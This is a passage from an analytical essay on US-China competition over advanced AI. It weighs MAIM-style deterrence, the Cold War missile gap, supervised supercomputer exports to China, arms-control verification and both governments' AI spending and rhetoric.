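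(1 − q)V > qL.

A rival can deter bids by stopping more than half of them if V equals L, but it has to stop more than 91% if V is ten times L. MAIM starts from the premise that the prize is enormous, so it needs either very good detection or a very severe punishment. War would be a more severe punishment than hacking, but the threat of it is harder to believe.

### How much each side would have to see

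*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary in the online AI magazine AI Frontiers, argues that neither country could watch the other closely enough. Chips and data centers are comparatively easy to watch, but a better algorithm could bring a sudden advance without a matching change in either. The commentary's example is DeepSeek's R1, a comparatively inexpensive Chinese model whose release in January 2025 surprised American officials. A breakthrough might also come and go too quickly for the rival to get a clear picture of it. Several companies may pursue superintelligence at many sites, giving spies more to cover.

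A state watching a rival can miss a real bid for superintelligence, or it can attack an ordinary project. In AI Frontiers' example of the second mistake, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States takes this for a push toward superintelligence.

Even fairly accurate intelligence could produce many such mistakes if real bids are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 large computing projects are bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 10% of the ordinary projects. Of its roughly 14 alarms, only four or five would be real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent project about two times in three. If the agency wrongly flagged only 2% of the ordinary projects, about 70% of its alarms would be real, but the other 30% could still lead to unjustified attacks on a nuclear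 power.

DeepSeek's R1 showed that a country could follow the leaders with relatively few chips, but a country seeking dominance would have to take the lead, which would probably still require a very large number of them. Tracking chips is therefore a reasonable way to narrow the search for such an effort, although it would reveal much less about what the chips are used for.

*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates part of the problem. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to develop ways of telling dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also suggest watching what leading scientists do, and expect spying on AI projects to be relatively easy. If AI comes to need less computing power or fewer central sites, they look to AI-assisted verification. The commentary objects that these tools do not exist yet and might come too late.

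*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China would probably have time to notice an American project and respond if the path from advanced AI to superintelligence takes months or years. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, but that would break with a fairly steady trend.

A slow path has a drawback for MAIM, however, because there may be no obvious moment when a rival's project becomes dangerous enough to attack. Mazarr expects such a path in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, with progress coming in many small steps and at different times in different fields. On a fast path the danger would be easier to recognize, but a state might have no time to act against it. MAIM works best in between, when progress is slow enough to follow but still crosses a line that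 both sides can recognize in advance. Whether AI will develop that way is unknown.

Mazarr also doubts that the threat is believable. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also expected each side to watch the other's progress so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." MAIM's supporters could answer that a few well-chosen cyberattacks might be enough, but this depends on the target staying vulnerable to hacking. *Against racing to AGI* concedes that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only missile threats would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

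### A reason to hide more

A state that expects attacks on any AI project that looks too advanced also has reason to disguise its best work and scatter its chips. AI Frontiers adds that such a state might spread false information to make its progress look slower. This secrecy would protect against sabotage but also give rivals a reason for it, since they could not be sure what was being hidden. Spying could make this worse, because an agent who learns how far a rival has come may also steal the methods behind that progress.

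MAIM, by contrast, would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's projects and was sufficiently able to sabotage them, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Each side must therefore leave its own projects partly exposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang even recommend building data centers in remote areas, so that an attack would spare civilians. A government would probably not agree to leave its projects exposed unless it could confirm that its rival's were equally exposed.

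The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. As Mazarr points out, MAD relied on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. Submarines could stay hidden at sea without weakening deterrence, because the other side needed only to know that they existed. Under MAIM, each side has to find the other's project before it succeeds, so anything hidden weakens the arrangement.

Mazarr proposes that the two countries instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each continues its own AI development and prepares its society to withstand AI-related harm. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing it. These proposals rely less on perfect knowledge of the rival, but secrecy is still a problem for them. Mazarr wants the United States to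 learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each government would make it harder for the other to gather intelligence. Revealing a state's total computing power without the exact location of every chip might ease this conflict, but only if its rival believed the total.

Uncertainty could also make an attack less likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when a state might use force to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. According to RAND's summary of the research, doubts about AGI might increase the pressure to act early, but they might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger of unclear size and timing. A government that knew exactly how close its rival was would lose that reason to wait. It would have less need to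 attack if the rival was far behind, but it might feel compelled to attack if a breakthrough was weeks away.

The risk of an attack depends on what leaders believe about AI as well as what they know about their rival. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the RAND research finds an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power. The risk rises further if they expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever reaches AGI first. IAPS gives a reason to doubt that the military power would be decisive, arguing that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal before the rival could intervene. Mazarr sees little sign that either government currently expects a sudden, decisive shift. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts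 expect a more gradual contest.

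## The Cold War record: missile estimates and supercomputer exports

The US government has released many of the secret estimates its officials relied on during the Cold War. In the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961, those officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in long-range missiles. Also during the Cold War, the United States and its allies made an early attempt to control computing power by selling China some advanced computers on condition that foreign staff could monitor them.

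### What US intelligence expected

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. In December, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a 1968 review that forms part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz called this the greatest overestimate of the period.

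The figure was an estimate of Soviet production capacity, not a forecast. In August 1958 CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* again gave a capacity of 500 missiles, now by 1961 or 1962. The analysts explained in footnotes that they had picked the number arbitrarily and were not predicting how many missiles the Soviet Union would want. They had no direct evidence that it was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. These qualifications had little effect on public debate. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

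Later that year the analysts changed their approach. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to run 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but it had run only 25. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The next major estimate, in February 1960, therefore forecast the force that the Soviet Union would probably build. The table compares that forecast with later estimates and with the actual number of launchers.

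| Date | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | no figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

Even the low end of the first forecast for mid-1961 was 35 times too high. The Soviet Union kept testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and it flew well, so analysts assumed the Soviet military would deploy it widely. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy very few of these cumbersome rockets and wait for a better design. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so analysts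 did not take the lack of visible launch sites to mean that none existed.

Some of them calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers, but they could find no trace of such an effort. Air Force intelligence replied that American spying was missing the evidence. In a briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates, wrote that his analysts would have preferred to give no deployment figures, but that the threat was too important to leave without a number.

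Some officials wanted to plan for the worst case. In January 1960 a new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because analysts now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why they had changed the standard. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief asked for estimates to include the largest force the Soviet Union could have. Yet the forecast of February 1960 was meant to be a probable figure, and it was still far off. A planner who ignored the worst case and used the middle of the range would have made much the same mistake.

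### How the gap closed

The most important new evidence came from Corona, a secret American satellite program that took photographs from orbit and dropped the film to Earth in capsules. Corona produced its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960 and its first of an ICBM site that December. In May 1961 the CIA also circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who was spying for the United States and Britain. Penkovsky called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted to appear to have a huge ICBM program when the real one barely existed.

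Another clue came in October 1960, when a new type of missile exploded at the Soviet test range while technicians were repairing it fully fueled. The explosion killed or injured hundreds of people. American analysts gradually realized that the Soviet Union was developing a replacement for the SS-6, which helped to explain why it had deployed so few SS-6s. The disaster also shows the danger of haste in a weapons race, but it is weak evidence that uncertainty about a rival makes people careless, because the immediate pressure was a launch deadline.

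By September 1961 US intelligence had good coverage of more than half of the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. Analysts could recognize launch sites because they resembled installations known from the test range. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the existing force at 10 to 25 launchers, which was still too high, but its forecast for mid-1963 was about right. The Air Force disagreed and expected about 250 launchers by then.

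Although better information had removed one fear, the same estimate confirmed another by strengthening the evidence for 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

### What the United States built

The United States was meanwhile planning a much larger force of its own. In March 1961, when estimates of Soviet strength were still far too high, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris missile submarines and to expand production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. The first Minutemen entered service in late 1962, a year after the correction, and the force eventually reached 1,000. Gresham's popular history mentions a figure of 10,000 missiles in its account of how Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled the size of the force.

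If the mistaken estimates had been the main reason for the program, it should have shrunk once analysts corrected them. It survived partly because CIA analysts still expected rapid Soviet growth. They believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or more a year from about 1963. American planners had to order missiles years ahead, so they could not safely plan for the current Soviet force alone.

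Domestic politics also played a large part. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, usually gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, and the Army and Navy tended to give the lowest. Parkinson and Potter judge that the 36 dissenting footnotes in an August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the individual services. Air Force generals publicly challenged President Dwight Eisenhower's defense policy, with support from leading senators. Two of those senators, Kennedy and Johnson, won the presidency and vice presidency that November. The election was very close, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) describes the missile gap as an influence on it.

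The timing shows roughly how much misperception and politics each contributed, though no exact division is possible. Misperception made the build-up seem urgent and helped to start it, but it cannot by itself explain the final size, because most of the deployment came after the error was known. Stoertz similarly concluded that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and put more weight on the shock of Soviet successes in 1957. As a CIA official, he had some reason to prefer that conclusion.

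The United States responded to a Soviet bluff, protected by secrecy, by building real missiles. This build-up could also give the Soviet Union a real reason to build. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) included a warning that American plans to protect missiles in hardened sites would sharply raise the number of ICBMs the Soviet Union needed.

### Computers sold under supervision

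The United States could only observe Soviet missiles from a distance, but with its allies it controlled the supply of advanced computers and could bargain for access to the ones they sold. The allies coordinated limits on exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM, which began restricting computers in 1958. Computers could help China design nuclear weapons, but China also wanted them for weather forecasting and oil exploration, and Western companies wanted the sales.

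*Computers for China* (Gong 2025) describes how governments decided two export cases in the 1970s. In 1975 the United States refused to let the American company Burroughs sell China a B-7700, a general-purpose machine. Its many possible uses called for strict on-site safeguards, which China would not accept. The French subsidiary of Control Data, another American company, had meanwhile agreed to supply a Cyber 172, which was just as advanced but had the much narrower purpose of processing seismic data from offshore oil exploration.

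US officials wanted the Cyber's use restricted for at least three years. Control Data instead offered to station one person beside it for 18 months, with possible later visits. The Chinese importer agreed in principle but did not grant that person unrestricted access to the machine. The United States approved the sale in October 1976, and the computer arrived in September 1979. It was far larger than anything capitalist companies had sold to China before, though not a supercomputer by the standards of the time. The terms were milder than those for Soviet buyers because the State Department accepted a letter about the machine's use in place of a formal statement.

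Supervision of this kind continued for more powerful machines. IBM had to post three employees beside a supercomputer sold to China to make sure nobody ran nuclear simulations after hours, according to the South China Morning Post's *China supercomputer start-up plays the patriot card*. US export regulations in the 1990s also listed daily inspection of usage logs among the safeguards a license could require. A person on site and a record of jobs could show whether a machine was doing the work its owner had declared, unless the owner disguised the jobs or tampered with the log.

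The system worked less well as sales grew. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department thought it futile to try to visit computers exported to China until the two governments agreed on visits in June 1998. The department had checked 104 exported machines without finding a problem, but had not yet checked another 286, nearly two-thirds of them exports to China. GAO added that two computers in one unfinished check might have gone to a military user.

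Sharing also made it difficult to know who was using a supercomputer, even when its location was known. A speaker at a US Senate hearing in the late 1990s said that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was offering time on an American supercomputer to research institutes across the country, and argued that some of them surely worked on weapons. Proof of military use was hard to find. Domino Theory's *Remember the JH-7* describes the public evidence that China designed a fighter-bomber on an American supercomputer as circumstantial.

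### The "glass house"

A popular Chinese story presents this supervision as a national humiliation. In the usual version, China buys an American computer for oil exploration or weather forecasting, and the Americans insist on keeping it in a glass room. Foreign staff control access to the room and watch everything the Chinese scientists do. China then decides to build its own supercomputer, the Galaxy, or YH-1, which it completes in 1983.

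Parts of the story are plausible. The Cyber 172 was for oil exploration and came with a foreign monitor, and IBM later kept staff beside its machines. China also had practical reasons to resent its dependence. According to Our China Story (2024), China had to send oil and mineral data abroad for processing, which was expensive and let foreign experts see the data. But there is no good evidence for the glass room itself, and the story gets the main cause of the Galaxy project wrong.

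*The Development and Innovation of the First Supercomputer YH-1 in China* (Si and Feng, 2021) draws on the developers' archives and interviews. It finds that China built the YH-1 mainly to design a second generation of nuclear weapons, which required simulations too large for the country's existing computers. Military officials asked for a proposal in 1972, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project in November 1977, almost two years before the Cyber 172 arrived. The Cyber's arrival therefore cannot have started the project, though resentment of monitored machines may have added to support for it.

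Foreign restrictions affected the Galaxy's design. The engineers modeled it on the Cray-1, a leading American supercomputer, but they had only the user manual and no hardware drawings. They could not match the Cray-1's fastest circuits, so they made the Galaxy process two sets of data at once. They also imported chips and other equipment when Chinese versions were not good enough. The finished machine could perform 100 million operations a second.

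China wanted a supercomputer mainly for weapons work, which Western safeguards on exported machines existed to prevent. Gentler monitoring would have caused less offense, but China would still have needed its own machine for that work.

### What an inspection gives away

A buyer may tolerate a foreign technician to get a computer, but a state that already has what it needs has less reason to admit one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring close enough to verify an agreement can also reveal enough to weaken the state being monitored.

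In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other checks. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ (tau). Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the promise holds if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses if the other state finds out. G is the gain from being newly armed instead of punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. If, to use invented numbers, λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, the agreement needs a detection rate of at least 37.5%. If cheating became quicker and λ rose to 30%, with everything else unchanged, the required rate would be about 71%.

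More access can raise the detection rate, but inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable or how few weapons it holds. Above some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by using this knowledge against its rival than by keeping the agreement. If the required detection rate is 71% and openness becomes too dangerous above 50%, no agreement can satisfy both states, even though both would be better off with one.

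In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over intermediate-range missiles, which were too small and mobile for satellites to count reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused because it feared that inspectors would study its other weapons, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept such inspections at their own sensitive factories either. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed close inspection of only one production facility, where a sensor at the exit would show whether a missile was a banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both sides accepted the remaining risk of cheating and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

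This case fits the theory well, but it does not isolate the effect of the new inspections, because Soviet leaders had also concluded by then that their military objected more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets. Political willingness may have to come before a technical solution, as Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues.

Satellites sometimes avoid the problem because they can observe a country without its permission. After an earlier attempt failed in 1964, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellite surveillance. Where inspectors are necessary, a state may refuse to admit them even if it is not hiding weapons. Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s largely because its leaders feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Senior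 American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons programs, but Iraq had suspended those programs by 1996.

### Where chips differ from missiles

A missile launcher has one purpose, so counting launchers came close to measuring the threat. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so counting them reveals less. Coe and Vaynman's study of the years between the world wars gives a closer comparison. The great powers managed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit air forces, because a country could quickly turn civilian aircraft and their factories to military use. A large data center is hard to hide and slow to build, like a battleship, but its owner can easily change its use, as with an aircraft factory.

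Private ownership further weakens the comparison. One government decided how many Minutemen to buy, so a corrected estimate could in principle have changed the order, but many private companies order AI chips, each for its own reasons. Private ownership could also make inspections easier or harder. Coe and Vaynman expect civilian sites to hold fewer military secrets, which should make them safer to open to inspectors. But a data center may hold valuable AI models, confidential customer data and work for the armed forces.

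The missile gap shows that a narrow range of estimates can still be wrong. ChinaTalk's highest figure for China's AI compute is less than three times its lowest. The February 1960 range for Soviet launchers was proportionally even narrower, yet the true number was far outside it. That range was a forecast about a closed country, based largely on indirect evidence, whereas analysts today can also use company records and chip sales. But anyone estimating hidden Chinese compute would still face much the same problem as the missile analysts, who could not tell whether they had found nothing because nothing was there or because they had missed it.

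Chips also become outdated much faster than missiles. In 1993 the US government raised its speed threshold for a supercomputer about tenfold, from 195 million to 2 billion operations a second, because ordinary computers were catching up. An agreement limiting the number of AI chips would need similar revisions, or each side could replace old chips with much faster ones without exceeding the limit. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task in this respect, because plutonium made decades ago is still usable in a bomb and a limit set in kilograms doesn't go out of date.

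## Official statements and spending: are the two states racing each other?

Historians can compare the missile estimates of the 1950s with what the US government later bought. The comparable documents on AI are still secret, so the public evidence consists of speeches, published plans and budgets. These show what a government wants its voters, legislature and rival to believe, but they are weaker evidence of why it acts. An official who wants money for power plants, for example, has a reason to mention China whether or not China is the real motive. A statement is stronger evidence of motive if spending follows it, or if the decision it explains came soon after a move by the rival and would be hard to explain otherwise.

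### American race talk

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress, as its top recommendation, to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission advises Congress and cannot start programs itself. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

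The recommendation explicitly mentions racing, but the report's summary gives little sign that China was racing toward the same goal. Its introduction lists AI among several industries that China supports, alongside aviation, batteries and robotics, and mentions no Chinese AGI program. The commissioners received classified briefings, though, so they may have known more than they published. One of them, Michael Kuiken, gave Axios a more general reason in February 2025, saying that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. Someone who reasons this way would want to build quickly regardless of how much computing power China had.

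President Donald Trump's administration adopted the language of a race but not the AGI program. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), also known as the AI Action Plan, contains more than 90 proposed federal actions. According to its opening lines, which Asia Times quoted, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Those lines do not name the rival, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, took it to be China. Four months later, the White House issued *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which does not mention China. In it, Trump again described a race for dominance and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project."

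Cabinet members have been more direct. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research institute, opened with recent clips of senior officials. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was second and "trailing substantially," and that the United States aimed to keep its lead. Trump said the country was ahead of China "by a lot."

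These claims are almost the opposite of the warnings American officials gave during the missile gap. None of the statements quoted here includes an estimate of China's computing power or an argument that the United States must build more because China might be hiding some. A government can race to keep a lead, and officials who boast in public may plan for something worse in private. But the publicly stated motive is dominance, and a more accurate count of Chinese chips would do little to weaken it.

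### What the Genesis Mission became

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national AI project that the administration has announced. Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and secure cloud services in one platform where AI agents could test hypotheses and run research. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem, if funding was available. Scientific American noted that the order set no defined budget and came after large cuts to federal research funding.

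Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, valued the launch of the mission's projects at $5 billion. Even if the Department of Energy spent all of that on computers in one year, it would be less than 1% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026. By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The newest large awards were 12 grants worth a total of $159 million, for work that included simulating a fusion device, mapping underground heat and designing enzymes. The department published each project's purpose and leading institution. Some work at the national laboratories is secret, but this part of Genesis is an ordinary public research program, despite the unusually martial language used to introduce it.

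The Genesis Mission may not be entirely new spending. Reports said the Department of Energy was diverting other research funds to it, but the mission's leader, Darío Gil, disputed them in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The mission's declared goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which officials could have wanted even without a rival. But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the mission also lists staying ahead in the AI race among its purposes.

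The names of recent programs can mislead. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," so "superintelligence" in the Energy Department's announcement means ordinary AI. Days later, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force to coordinate federal AI policy, with members including the head of the consumer protection agency and the government's personnel director. A foreign analyst who knew only the name could easily be alarmed, because it sounds like a crash program to build machines that surpass people. Chinese officials have little excuse for misreading it, since *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), a report from China's state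 news agency, Xinhua, described both the group's coordinating role and the order on terminology.

### What China has planned

China's largest national program for computing infrastructure began too early to be a response to the current American build-up. In February 2022 the government approved eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers under a program called "Eastern Data, Western Compute," which was meant to send work from the crowded eastern cities to inland regions with cheaper land and electricity. The first broad US controls on AI chips came that October, and ChatGPT was released in November.

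In October 2023, China's industry ministry and five other bodies set a national target of more than 300 exaflop/s of total computing power by 2025, with 35%, or about 105 exaflop/s, suited to AI. The chatbot boom and the chip controls had both begun by then, and either could have influenced the target. But Chinese planners routinely set numerical goals for many kinds of infrastructure, so the timing alone doesn't show why they set this one.

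Chinese leaders use competitive language too. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI called the technology "a new focus of international competition" and set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should rely on itself in AI and concentrate on practical applications. The government's "AI Plus" initiative, issued that August, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these targets without having the world's best model, but it would need a lot of computing power to run AI for that many people.

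The best evidence that China is responding directly to the United States is its drive to make its own chips after the American export controls. Chan compared this effort to the Manhattan Project, and China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" in this field. Both the timing and the stated reason link the effort to the United States, which is rare in the public record. But China was trying to replace supplies that the United States had cut off, and it would have needed to do that even if it had known exactly how many data centers the United States had.

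### Whose money pays for the computers

Companies pay for most of the American build-up. Chan testified in April 2026 that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year. The table lists this with other sums, including a financing plan that a Chinese state-owned bank announced in January 2025.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Average per year |
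|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 | $650 billion |
| Microsoft alone | about $80 billion | 2025 | about $80 billion |
| Alibaba | over $53 billion | three years | about $18 billion |
| Bank of China's plan | 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) | five years | about $27 billion |

The sums are not strictly comparable because building costs less in China, Alibaba is one of several large Chinese buyers, and the bank's figure covers financing for the whole AI industry. Even so, the four American companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each in one year, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure.

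If American technology companies only wanted to stay ahead of China, they could spend much less. They are also competing with one another for customers. Microsoft would still have to keep up with Amazon and Google if every Chinese AI company closed tomorrow. On the Brookings podcast, Chan attributed the spending to a contest among American AI developers to reach AGI first.

Washington still has some influence over how fast the companies build, through permits, electricity supply and regulation, and talk of a race may matter most here. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, observed that the administration often uses the idea of a race to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. Even if a race did not cause the companies' plans, it could still help remove obstacles to them.

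China's smaller budgets could show that its leaders do not want to race, but Chan also says that Chinese developers lack chips and capital, and spending alone may not reveal which explanation is right. Better evidence would be what Chinese companies did if they could suddenly buy as many of the best chips as they wanted. Much larger training runs would suggest that shortages had been holding them back, while a surge in ordinary services would support the view that China mainly wants to put AI to use.

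### Is there a race?

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a proposal by Harris and Harris (2025), makes the strongest version of the argument that China is already racing. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise on AI and national security, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They concluded that "the race to superintelligence is already on." As evidence, they cited the 1 trillion yuan plan, which came within days of Stargate, an American data center project that had announced $100 billion in committed funding. They valued the Chinese plan at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China, and thought it could be the first decisive move in a national superintelligence strategy.

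Stargate was announced two days before the bank's five-year financing program. The timing is suggestive, but it is weak evidence that the program was a response, because two days is enough time to move up a press release but hardly enough to design the program itself. The money was to support the whole industry, including robotics and other applications, and the public terms did not reserve it for a single superintelligence effort. The price adjustment makes sense for wages and construction, but less so for imported chips, which are not cheaper just because Chinese salaries are lower.

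The Harrises also pointed to reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports because they knew possible trade or state secrets. This suggests that Chinese officials considered the company's work valuable, but they might protect it the same way whether they wanted to build superintelligence or just to stop a foreign competitor from hiring DeepSeek's engineers.

Chan and R. David Edelman, a former White House official, told Brookings that the idea of a single race is too simple, though they disagreed about which country it fits better. Chan described American developers as focused on AGI almost as an ideology, and sees Chinese policymakers as mainly interested in wide use of AI. Edelman thought race talk in the United States was largely a justification added after the fact, useful because Americans respond well to competition. He said the race is "more baked into the dynamic" in China,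 with real political and economic pressure behind it.

These views fit together if the two governments are competing for different things. China can be under strong pressure to stop relying on American technology and to spread AI through its economy without trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI, as Chan acknowledged. If one of them came close to building it, or if military uses began to look decisive, the government could change its priorities before it updated its published plans.

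The claim that race talk serves lobbying also has some support. The 2024 commission wanted large federal contracts for AI and data center companies, and one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. Companies that want fewer rules and faster permits benefit if officials believe China is close behind. None of this shows that the speakers were insincere or that their warnings were wrong.

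Statements meant for a domestic audience also reach the rival. A Chinese planner who hears a cabinet secretary speak of an "AI arms race" cannot be sure that the real purpose is to win support for new power plants, so the cautious response is to take the words seriously. Edelman noted that American companies have announced many more data center projects than are on the way to completion. A rival who counted the announcements would also overestimate the build-up, even if no one had hidden anything.

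In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The Manhattan Project is a particularly poor guide to how a government would build AI. The army ran the wartime project with government money and kept entire towns secret. In AI, private companies already own the computers and employ the experts, and they need to sell products while they do the research.

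### Proposals for a closed national project

The Harrises nevertheless wanted a national superintelligence effort with much tighter security. They believed that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Because American agencies do not spy on domestic companies, China might at times know more about OpenAI's latest progress than the US government did. On this view, the existing secrecy keeps officials in Washington uninformed without stopping foreign spies.

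The Harrises' plan was less like the Manhattan Project than the comparison suggests. Most of the specialists they interviewed doubted that a government department could manage such fast-moving work day to day, so the Energy Department would supervise while companies did the building. The large cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, close to 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. The Harrises therefore expected private investors to provide much of the money in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for what investors neglect, such as protection against spies, research on keeping AI under control, and oversight of the people in charge.

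They did not think the project's existence could be kept secret. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officers to energy experts, agreed that a single site would use too much electricity to hide. Spreading the computers across several states would not solve the problem, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. They wrote that China would know about the project from the start, and would speed up its own work and try to sabotage the American effort.

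This comes close to predicting that the project would cause the race it was meant to win. The Harrises answered that China could hardly push much harder than it already was. Their answer is somewhat persuasive if chips limit how much China can build, but China could still use its existing chips differently. Those chips are now divided among many companies and public computing centers, which use them for services as well as research. If the Chinese government became convinced that the US was trying to build superintelligence, it could take some of them for a single program of its own.

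The proposal also included American operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects, which would give China a further reason to hide them. But the Harrises argued that if the United States could follow Chinese progress more closely, it might be able to decide against building superintelligence if nobody knows how to control it, an option it does not have now. A government that does not know how far its rival has progressed may feel unable to make that choice.

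The administration has since announced something quite different. It gave the Energy Department a national AI mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but used it to fund research in fields such as fusion and biology. In September 2026, Trump had the leading companies' executives sign a voluntary accord instead of bringing the companies into one secure program. The accord calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of AI models, but largely leaves the companies to police themselves.

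A classified program could still exist, since governments can hide a budget for decades. But if the specialists the Harrises interviewed were right about electricity, a project large enough to compete with the leading companies would be hard to hide, because its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines would be visible.

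## Supercomputer rankings and official figures: what each side discloses

Outsiders can see a computing center's buildings and power lines but not the speed of its computer. Scientific supercomputers' speeds are often public because operators run a standard test and send the result to the TOP500. But participation is voluntary, and China stopped entering its best machines just as they became the fastest in the world.

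### How China's fastest machines left public view

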